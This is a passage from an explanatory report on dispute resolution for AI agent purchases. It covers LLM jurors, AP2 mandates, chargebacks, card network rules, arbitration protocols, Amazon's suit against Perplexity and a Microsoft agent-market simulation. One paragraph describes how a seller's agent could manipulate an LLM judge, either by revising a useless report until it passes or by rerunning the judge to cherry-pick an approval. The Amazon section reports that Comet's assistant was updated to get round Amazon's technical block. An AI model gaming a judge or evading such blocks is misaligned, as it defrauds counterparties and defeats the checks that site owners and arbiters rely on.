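One participant in the forum discussion had used a language model to approve deliveries and found that about 4% of verdicts changed when the model judged the same evidence again. All were borderline cases, the kind most likely to be disputed. The model's confidence ratings did not reliably identify them, since it gave ratings of 0.9 to verdicts that changed on the next run. Another participant explained that a hosted model's output can vary even at its most predictable setting, because the provider processes requests in batches and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic.

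The choice of model matters more. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of the Kleros team describe giving 99 of the Lemon disputes to language models, with the same instructions the human jurors received.

| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

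Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results. It agreed with its successor in 88 cases, but a judge that always sided with Lemon would have agreed with it in 85. At least one version favoured the customer in 15 cases, and both did in only four of those.

One of the changed verdicts concerned a charge of about $60 to a card that the customer had not used since 2022. Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised the charge. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud, while Opus 4.8 ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim, even though Lemon's defence was weak. Lawyers could defend either view. The experiment shows that upgrading the model can change the legal rule a court applies, but it can't show which model was more accurate, because it had no set of correct answers.

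Advanced models closely matched the final rulings in prediction market disputes, but a judge in a private trade depends mostly on what the two sides submit, which gives both a chance to manipulate it. If a seller's agent knows the model, prompt and list of requirements, it can keep revising a report until the judge approves it, even if the report is useless. It could also exploit the judge's inconsistency. If a report passes 30% of the time, an agent that runs the judge five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to present as evidence. The manifest's designers are considering a fixed schedule for which runs count. These risks are inferred from the design, and the forum discussion includes no measurements of how often such tricks succeed.

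### When jurors make the same mistakes

Adding jurors helps if each is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. Schuh gives the standard formula for the chance that a majority of N jurors is correct when each is correct with probability p, where the sum runs from k = (N + 1)/2 to N:

Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

| How often each juror is right | Jury of 3 | Jury of 31 |
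|---|---|---|
| 70%, with independent mistakes | 78% | 99% |
| 40%, with independent mistakes | 35% | 13% |
| 70%, with identical mistakes | 70% | 70% |

Copies of one model are likely to be close to the last row. If a forged document fools one copy, it will probably fool the rest, so 31 copies may be little better than one. Running a model many times reduces random variation but can't correct a consistent bias. In the Lemon cases, 10 of the 11 verdicts that changed between versions moved towards the company. If every juror ran the same model, an upgrade like that would move the whole jury at once.

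The Kleros team recommends juries made up of different models, which would be affordable because models cost much less than people. But paying jurors to agree discourages them from using different models. Suppose 60% of jurors run model A, 40% run model B, and the two models disagree about a case. In a jury of three with no appeal, a juror running A will be in the majority 84% of the time, and a juror running B only 64%. Jurors who want to earn more therefore have a reason to switch to A, even if B is more accurate. Kleros launched a court for AI jurors in 2025. Such a court may need to reserve seats for different models.

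### Who holds the tokens and writes the rules

Anyone who holds most of the staked PNK, Kleros's token, can decide a case alone. DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects, has listed all PNK as worth $5.79 million, with $2.2 million of it staked. At that price, an attacker could gain a majority of the stake by buying and staking slightly more than $2.2 million of the remaining tokens. The purchase would be difficult because only about $4,200 of PNK changed hands in a day. It would equal more than 500 days of trading at that rate and would drive up the price. Existing holders with enough tokens, alone or together, wouldn't need to buy any.

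These figures limit the size of the disputes that a token court can safely decide, because under Schuh's rule the amount at stake must stay below the cost of buying or bribing a majority. The $7 million Ukraine market was worth more than the total value of all PNK at DefiLlama's price.

As a last defence, Kleros users could move to a copy of the system and leave an attacker with tokens in a version nobody wants. In 2021 Kleros had no built-in way to do this, so it depended on people agreeing to move. Moving would also take time, and a buyer's agent whose money had already gone to the seller might not get it back.

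Token holders also vote on each court's policies, fees and minimum stake, with one vote per token, and can replace the programs that run the court. A large holder could therefore change the policy on what counts as proof instead of bribing jurors in individual cases. Accord has no such token vote, but each of its courts can have an authority that can change the terms with 48 hours' notice, and a group of key holders can replace the code until a planned freeze, so users have to watch the authority and the key holders instead.

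With AI judges, much of this power moves to whoever chooses the model. A company that knew about the Lemon results could write Opus 4.8 into its standard contract, and few customers would know why. Even if both parties agree on a model, its provider may retire it before the contract ends.

A 2025 Argentine resolution lets government-approved private bodies handle consumer complaints against companies that sign up, and a ruling becomes legally binding if the consumer agrees to it. Kleros welcomed the change because it would give its rulings legal force. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) likewise presents Kleros as an addition to the courts rather than a replacement for them. A smart contract can pay out only the money it already holds, so a winner who is owed more still needs a court, or someone else with power over the loser's assets.

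## Card networks and arbitration bodies: who decides when an agent buys the wrong thing

Most people who lose money on an online purchase ask their bank to reverse the card payment. Few go to court, and even fewer take the dispute to a jury of token holders. Businesses that disagree about a contract often hire a private arbitrator. Card networks and arbitration bodies are now adapting these systems to AI agents, but so far they have done more to record what an agent bought than to decide who pays for its mistakes.

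### One wrong filter, bought through AP2

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find and buy a replacement fridge filter for up to $40. Overnight, the agent buys one for $36 that doesn't fit. If it used the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, there will be signed digital records, called mandates, of what the customer authorised.

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. *Agents of Commerce* describes an intent mandate, which set rules such as a top price, and a cart mandate, which covered the sale. According to PayPal, a payment mandate then showed the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer had been present. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may spend. Each can be open, setting limits in advance,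 or closed, covering one exact purchase.

| First version | Version 0.2 | Who signs in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open Checkout and Payment Mandates | The customer |
| Cart mandate | Closed Checkout Mandate | The customer if present, otherwise the agent |
| Payment mandate | Closed Payment Mandate | The customer if present, otherwise the agent |

The customer was asleep, so the purchase would go like this:

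1. The agent turns the request into limits. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows them to the customer, who signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the filter and its price.
3. The agent signs the two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
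4. The company that keeps the customer's card details checks that $36 is within the limits and gives the agent a payment credential. The card network may check the limits too.
5. The merchant compares the order with the checkout it signed and with the limits on what the agent may buy. Its payment processor then takes the money.
6. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

An agent provider on a trusted list can sign in place of the customer. The evidence that the customer agreed is then only as reliable as the provider.

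If the customer complains, whoever judges the dispute can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. If the agent had paid $80, these records would show that the payment companies allowed a purchase above the limit. If the merchant had shipped a different filter, they would show what it had agreed to supply. But if the only limits were "fridge filter" and "$40", every check succeeds and the mandates show a valid purchase, with no record of why the agent chose that filter.

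The agent may even have made the mistake before the customer signed, because AP2 leaves it to the agent to turn a request into limits. For example, the customer may have typed the fridge's model number and the agent may have left it out. If the customer approves the limits without noticing, the signed record helps the merchant.

### Evidence without a rule for the loss

Aashis Luitel describes a worse case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent permission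 to check out, and the retailer can't see that this task was only to search.

AP2 should help here, because the agent would have no signed mandate to buy a shirt. But AP2 "does not decide who bears the loss", according to *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Stuff's version of Luitel's article. AP2 also does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. All of this is outside its stated scope. The agent and the merchant can both supply the Checkout Mandate, so if the agent's provider has deleted its copy, the customer has to ask the merchant, who may be the opponent in the dispute.

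Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents like this to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the different companies' records.

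### How a chargeback moves the loss

Until lawmakers do more, the loss from the wrong filter mostly depends on card rules that predate AI agents. A chargeback reverses a card payment in four steps:

1. The customer complains to the bank that issued the card.
2. That bank credits the customer and claims the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant.
3. The merchant accepts this or sends evidence that the charge was proper.
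4. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can rule.

The card network is a powerful arbiter because the customer's bank and the merchant's bank have both agreed to its rules. TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, a newsletter from an AI agent company, lists the evidence Visa accepts from a merchant in a dispute when the card was not present. The list includes proof that the merchant verified the cardholder's identity, that the goods reached a verified address, and that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase. An agent shopping from a data centre might not use any device the customer has used before, so the merchant may be unable to show a device match.

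US law protects customers best against payments they didn't authorise. It caps a credit card holder's liability for those at $50, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card networks' "zero liability" rules go further, with some conditions. The issuing bank pays first but can pass the loss to the merchant's side, unless the merchant shows that the customer properly authorised the payment. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that when goods don't arrive, the issuer has to credit the customer after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant again bears the loss.

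The wrong filter doesn't fit either description, because the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* considers a similar purchase under Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer starts without actual authority. A customer who gave an agent access to the account and told it to shop has probably authorised whatever it buys, including the wrong filter at double the price.

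| What happened | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card | The merchant, or the issuing bank if the merchant has good evidence |
| The merchant sent nothing, or the wrong filter | The merchant |
| The customer's agent ordered the wrong filter | The customer, unless the merchant accepts a return |
| The agent spent more than the customer allowed | Unclear |

Regulation E recognises only authorised and unauthorised transfers, so it is unclear how it treats a payment by an agent that had some authority to spend but exceeded its limit. FBT Gibbons found no regulator's guidance on this. Credit cards come under Regulation Z instead, so the same mistake may end differently depending on which type of card the agent used. A related problem arises with fraud in the United Kingdom, where banks reimburse many customers whom criminals trick into sending money. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) observes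 that if a criminal tricks the agent instead, the payment may remain legally authorised even though the customer made no real judgment about it.

Better records could therefore make customers worse off in some disputes. A merchant without proof of authorisation often loses a chargeback, whoever made the mistake. A signed AP2 mandate gives the merchant that proof, so the customer bears the cost of the agent's error.

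Without such proof, merchants have good reason to turn agents away. If a shop that earns $3.60 on each $36 filter has a chargeback decided against it and never gets the filter back, it loses $32.40, the profit on nine other sales. If one order in ten ended this way, the shop would make no money from agents. Goodwin adds that payment processors can penalise or drop merchants with too many chargebacks.

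### What Visa, Mastercard and American Express have changed

Card rules divide payments into those that a cardholder makes in person or online and those that a merchant makes later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. The filter purchase fits neither group, because the customer was asleep and had never dealt with this merchant. Bank security checks also tend to stop such a purchase, as FBT Gibbons explains. The bank checks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, but detects a data centre. It then texts the customer a passcode, which the agent can't enter.

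Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for this. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. The agent presents one signature that shows Visa's network has approved it, information that links it to a customer, and another signature over the payment details. Visa followed this with rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026, a date that Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, give. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* lists four requirements:

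- payment instructions that the customer has defined
- a check of the customer's identity
- the customer's acknowledgement of responsibility
- order confirmations that someone keeps for 120 days

Visa's rulebook makes the consumer responsible for what the agent does, according to TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase*, while the company that supplies the agent's payment token plays no part in authorising or settling the payment. TinyFish also found no category in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides for a purchase in which an agent misread its instructions, so a customer would have to file the complaint under a category meant for something else. It found no place in a dispute file for the mandate, the record of what the customer authorised the agent to buy.

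When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in April 2026, Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. Mastercard instead handles agent payments through products such as Agent Pay. In March 2026, it and the bank Santander completed a payment that The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* calls Europe's first live end-to-end agent payment within a regulated banking framework. In a dispute, a bank would have to apply Mastercard's older rules on stored cards and authentication by analogy.

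In April 2026, American Express announced a plan to cover charges that result from an agent's error for eligible customers. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets two main conditions. The customer must have authorised an agent registered with American Express, and the agent must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. The announcement described the protection as a future offering, and the technical rules for registering agents were still unfinished.

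Somebody will have to decide what counts as an error. Tearsheet gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. The price is easy to check, but American Express would have to decide how quiet the room should be. A generous standard would attract customers but also false claims, since a guest who regretted the booking could blame the agent.

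### Attaching terms and an arbitrator to a contract

A business that buys a dataset from another business usually has fewer consumer protections, so its contract matters more. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs private arbitrations, and the technology company Integra Ledger released the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that payment systems show what someone paid and identity systems show who acted, but neither supplies the terms of the deal, the law that governs it, or the procedure for disputes.

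In the dataset trade, the protocol would work like this:

1. The seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. It has only one compulsory field, a link to the terms, and Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires these to be a self-contained document that an agent can download.
2. The seller can add a hash of the terms, an arbitration procedure, a jurisdiction and a contact for filing disputes. Another hash identifies the exact arbitration clause, so that nobody can quietly reword it.
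3. Before it commits, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates their hash and compares it with the one quoted for this purchase.
4. If the agent accepts, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
5. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy again and show that it matches the payment.

How firmly the buyer has consented depends on how much of this the two sides use. A draft of the Legal Context Protocol from shortly before the launch describes four levels:

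| Level | How the agent consents | What the parties gain |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | By going ahead with the purchase | The agent can find the terms |
| Provable | By going ahead with the purchase | Proof of exactly which terms applied |
| Signed | By signing the terms digitally | Proof that a particular party accepted them |
| Integrated | As the contract requires | Links to escrow, arbitration or private terms |

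The seller publishes the file, so the seller picks the arbitrator unless the buyer objects, although the AAA says that the parties choose how to resolve their disputes. People rarely object to online terms because they rarely read them. An agent can read them in seconds and reject a seller whose arbitrator its principal dislikes, if the principal has given it such a rule and other sellers offer something better.

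The AAA has an interest in that choice too. An example in one draft of the Legal Context Protocol names the AAA's Commercial Arbitration Rules, but another draft leaves the provider's name blank. Anyone may use the standard for free and name a different arbitrator, and the AAA and Integra plan to hand the standard over to a neutral foundation.

If the seller claims that the terms allowed old records and the buyer has a different version, the protocol's hash shows which version they agreed to. The hash can't fill gaps in the terms, so an arbitrator would still have to rule on the duplicate records. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol does not fix model mistakes or show whether an agent had authority to make the deal.

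### Drafts that would let agents start a dispute

Two Internet-Drafts propose ways to automate what happens after a complaint. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In *ADP* (2025), agents themselves submit disputes to a service, which applies rules the parties have agreed on and signs an award.

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026, *ADRP*) is more cautious. An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. The protocol covers only deals between businesses in the United States. It is a draft, not an IETF standard, written as an independent submission by one person at SwarmSync.AI, and it expires on 8 March 2027.

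Each principal would sign an arbitration mandate before its agent starts trading. The mandate would list the possible arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The principal could replace it at any time, but not for deals already under way.

Stone then separates disputes that code can settle from those that need judgment. Code can detect a broken signature, an expired authorisation or a purchase outside the agent's limits. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, using acceptance criteria that the parties wrote down beforehand. According to Stone, about 40% of decentralised arbitration cases depend on an unclear specification, so clear criteria would matter a great deal. A buyer who doesn't complain within the agreed period, 72 hours in the draft's example, can no longer dispute the purchase, and the seller gets paid.

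Small payments settle at once, with no right to dispute them. Larger ones fall into two tiers:

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a principal to act on a flag | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Who rules | A panel of AI arbitrators | Human arbitrators |
| Time allowed for the ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
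| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

The winner gets the fee back. A filer who loses forfeits the whole fee if the complaint was frivolous and half if it brought new evidence. The fee for a $600 dataset is $60, so a buyer who would recover the full price by winning and forfeit the full fee by losing gains on average by filing if the chance of winning is above about 9%. For a $2 purchase, the minimum fee of $1 raises that threshold to 33%.

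Requiring a principal to file keeps a faulty agent from starting thousands of lawsuits, but it also requires work from the person the agent was supposed to replace. A company whose agents raise 500 flags a day has 72 hours to deal with each one. The draft lets the company appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, but someone still has to pay that team.

The draft is also inconsistent about late rulings. In its table of deadlines, the buyer gets a refund if the arbitrators miss their deadline, but a later recommendation is to keep the money in escrow and appoint a new panel. Stone added that recommendation because a dishonest buyer could win an automatic refund by overloading the arbitrators.

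A random draw that anyone could check would pick the panel from a list of arbitrators, so neither side could choose a friendly judge. But SwarmSync itself would decide who was on the first list.

### Whom the agent's contract binds

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the customer owes the $36 for the filter. Fisher and McCormack (2026) write in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that the question to ask about an agent is whose authority it carries and within what limits. McCormack was the AAA's chief executive at the time.

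US law has long accepted contracts between machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A federal law gives effect to electronic signatures, and in 2024 a United Nations body published a model law on automated contracting that takes the same approach across borders. Courts therefore need only ask whether a transaction binds the human or company behind the machine. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that they don't need to decide whether the machine has intentions or counts as a person.

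A principal may be bound by a deal even if the agent had no permission to make it. Ballard Spahr's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the doctrine of ratification, under which someone who learns of an unauthorised deal and goes along with it becomes a party to it. For example, a company that keeps using a dataset after learning that its agent overspent on it may have accepted the price.

The law on payments is less settled than the law on contracts. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) found that there is generally no recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A court could hold a company to a contract its agent made while the company's bank was still disputing whether the payment had been authorised.

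An arbitrator's award has force because courts will enforce it. US courts normally turn an award into a judgment and can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias, or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers the contract gave. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards in much the same way. If an arbitrator orders a seller in another country to refund the dataset's buyer, the buyer can seek the money from the seller's bank account there, as well as from any funds in escrow.

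Awards made by AI are easier to challenge. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The American Arbitration Association already offers a service in which AI drafts the award, but its *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™ — Additional Terms of Use* (2025) provide for a human arbitrator to review the draft. Stone's AI panels for disputes up to $1,000 might not survive a challenge if no person took part in the ruling.

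### Where these institutions help and where they don't

Chargebacks are most useful when the seller has disappeared. If a merchant that took a card payment has closed down, its bank usually has to cover the loss, whereas an x402 payment is final. This does much to solve the problem of agents that cheat and return under a new name, because every seller needs a bank that will vouch for it and risk its own money. Fisher and McCormack add that card payments can be traced to people and companies whose identities a bank has checked.

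The chance to appeal is a limited advantage. A merchant can contest a chargeback, and the network can overrule the banks. But courts don't usually rehear the facts of an arbitration, so a business may be stuck with a bad arbitrator's decision. Stone's draft would allow an appeal to a panel of five.

The cost of these services doesn't shrink with the price of the purchase. A card processor's fee of 30 cents per payment would be more than 270 times the $0.0011 that one agent paid for a word count through x402, and Stone's minimum filing fee of $1 is about 900 times that price. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* accepts that arbitration after a purchase is uneconomic for many small payments. It suggests having a trusted program compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment.

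It also suggests settling small payments in batches. A million word counts come to $1,100, which is enough to justify a dispute. But batching requires the two agents to keep dealing with each other, and regular partners already have a reason to be honest. An agent that loses a tenth of a cent on a single purchase from a stranger should probably accept the loss and go elsewhere.

Delay is harder to work around. A card customer may not notice a wrong purchase until the monthly statement arrives, and by then a faulty agent could have repeated it hundreds of times. Limits in an AP2 mandate protect the customer better than a chargeback in such a case. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* lists a total budget, permitted payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of purchases among the limits a customer can set.

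The most serious objection is that an institution able to reverse payments can also refuse to make them. Visa approves the agents that its protocol recognises, American Express will cover only agents on its own register, and whoever keeps AP2's trusted lists can decide whose agents may sign for their customers. Every shop could refuse payments from a small developer's agent, even if the agent obeyed every law. The developer can't read all of the rules, because Visa leaves proprietary, competitive and some security information out of its published rulebook. FBT Gibbons expects that antitrust law will eventually have to deal with this power.

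## Marketplaces with one owner: Amazon against Perplexity and two experiments

Amazon does all six of an arbiter's jobs in its store: it opens accounts, ranks products, takes payments, checks returns, rules on complaints and suspends sellers. It also already turns some agents away. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. An appeals court has let the assistant keep using the store, but on narrow grounds. Amazon is trying other ways to keep agents out.

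### What Comet's assistant did

A customer who needs a fridge filter can ask Comet's assistant to get one. The assistant logs into the customer's Amazon account, looks at products and starts the purchase (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). It works through the customer's computer but depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

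Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon alleges in its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours with a software update. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November.

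Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. It called Comet's visits a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025) and complained that the assistant spoiled the shopping experience Amazon tailors to each customer. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. On appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

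Both companies could be right. A store has more trouble detecting fraud when agents pass as people, but it also loses advertising income when agents ignore ads, even if those agents are safe.

### Whose permission counts

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that would have kept Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts until the case ended. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes her ruling as covering access that continues after a website has prohibited it. She followed an earlier case in which Power Ventures kept entering Facebook accounts with the users' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

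The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban within days, so it never took effect. At a later hearing, the judges struggled to find the right comparison. One suggested that the customer gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the reasoning:

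1. The law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation.
2. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. On the evidence so far, the customer uses the tool to enter Amazon through the customer's own computer. Perplexity doesn't enter at all.
4. Amazon is therefore unlikely to win under either computer law.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary customers into criminals for using agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

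The court declined to set general rules for AI agents or to say whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, predicted closer scrutiny of what each agent's provider does. A provider that does too much for its users could count in law as the one entering the site, but nobody knows how much is too much. A provider whose agent shops from the provider's servers while the customer's laptop is off may be doing too much.

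Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true and the statement concerned what those servers do, it could reopen the question of who enters the store.

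### Keeping an agent out without a court

Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, without needing a court order. Amazon first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the assistant on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to.

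| How Amazon can resist an agent | Whom it acts against | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud law | The agent's provider | Unlikely to succeed against Perplexity, according to the appeals court |
| Terms of service | The customer | Still available to Amazon |
| Contract claims | The agent's provider | Amazon's new approach against Perplexity |
| A technical block | Any agent Amazon can recognise | In use against Muse |

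Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also objects that Muse skips Amazon's personalised pages and so shows people products that don't reflect their shopping history. When it launched Muse, Meta said the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so the dispute may spread and could keep OpenAI's Dots out of the store.

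An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying it should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for goods that Amazon sells itself. But many independent businesses also sell through Amazon, and when it blocks an agent, it turns away their customers too, though some of these businesses might want the sales.

Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. A website needs some power to refuse visitors to stop attacks, but its owner will tend to claim more power than that requires. If every site could set its own conditions for agents, people might break a contract just by failing to check a site's conditions. A law could require agents to identify themselves and allow stores to refuse them only for reasons such as fraud. Without that limit on refusals, an honest agent has a reason to hide its identity, because revealing it makes the agent easy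 to block.

Amazon's cloud business and Google both belong to the x402 Foundation, but rivals can share a payment protocol for agents without agreeing that any shop must accept an agent's money.

### Why trade gathers on a platform

Amazon's refusal matters because so many buyers and sellers already use its marketplace. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole studied businesses that have to attract two groups at once, such as shoppers and merchants. Such a platform can charge one group more to charge the other less, and how it divides the charges affects how much trade takes place.

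In this invented example, a platform could serve 100 buyers and 110 sellers. Compared with trading elsewhere, each buyer would gain between 0 and 5 per trade and each seller between 0 and 11, with gains spread evenly across each range. Every buyer could trade once with every seller, and each trade costs the platform 1. The total fee per trade is 6 in both rows.

| Buyer's fee | Seller's fee | Buyers who join | Sellers who join | Trades | Platform's profit |
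|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| 0 | 6 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

Letting buyers in for free brings 1,800 more trades, and no other pair of fees would earn the platform more. This helps explain why shoppers often pay nothing to use a marketplace while sellers pay commission and buy advertising.

Buyers and sellers also come to a platform because the other group is there, which economists call a network effect. A new platform with 5 sellers would offer each buyer 5 trades instead of 50, so buyers have little reason to try it, and sellers won't join without buyers. Reviews also discourage sellers from leaving, because a seller with thousands of good reviews on one platform may have to start from nothing on another. And as with the judge's records at the Champagne fairs, reviews are more useful when they cover more traders.

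The owner can then raise its fees until sellers are almost ready to leave. It can also charge for a high place in the search results, or put its own products there.

### What changes when agents can search everywhere

AI agents could weaken this hold by checking every shop before they buy. Rochet and Tirole found that when more buyers use several platforms, competition tends to lower sellers' fees, because a seller can leave an expensive platform and still reach those buyers elsewhere.

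Suppose a platform takes a 25% commission on the price of 6 in the dataset trade. The seller receives 4.50 and gains 0.50 after its costs. If the buyer's agent found the seller's own website and the two sides agreed on a price of 5, the seller would gain 1, and the buyer would gain 5 instead of 4.

But the platform may also protect the buyer against fraud. If it always refunds cheated buyers and the seller's website never does, a direct purchase is worth 5 to the buyer when the seller is honest and −5 when the seller isn't. Buying directly is then better on average only if the chance of being cheated is below 10%. So search won't reduce the platform's power much unless buyers also have some other source of trust, such as an escrow contract or a card payment.

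The agent also needs access to the platform's prices. If Amazon blocks it, the agent can't tell a customer whether Amazon or another shop is cheaper. Customers may then go to Amazon out of habit, or use an assistant Amazon provides.

### Magentic Marketplace: agents that took the first offer

Agents may not search as widely as this argument assumes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested them at Microsoft in a simulated market. Each customer's agent looked for the cheapest contractor or Mexican restaurant that met all the customer's requirements. The businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

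The customer valued a purchase that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $11 on average, the right meal was worth $22, so buying it for $10 left a gain of $12. If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating the customer had asked for, a $10 meal was a $10 loss.

In one version, the agents received a list of the three best businesses for their customer, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total gain. In a more realistic version, the agents had to write their own search queries and look through results in pages of ten. The leading models did worse in this version, but still better than a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements.

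When the initial search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, it won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third offer rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. These rates don't measure how much money customers lost by not waiting for other offers.

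If agents keep choosing this way, businesses will gain more from replying faster than from lowering their prices. A marketplace owner could also charge businesses to have their offers reach the customer first. Suppose a restaurant earns $5 from each order it wins, and the first offer wins 90% of the time but the third only 3%. Moving from third to first would earn the restaurant an average of $4.35 more for each order it competes for, and the owner could charge it almost that much.

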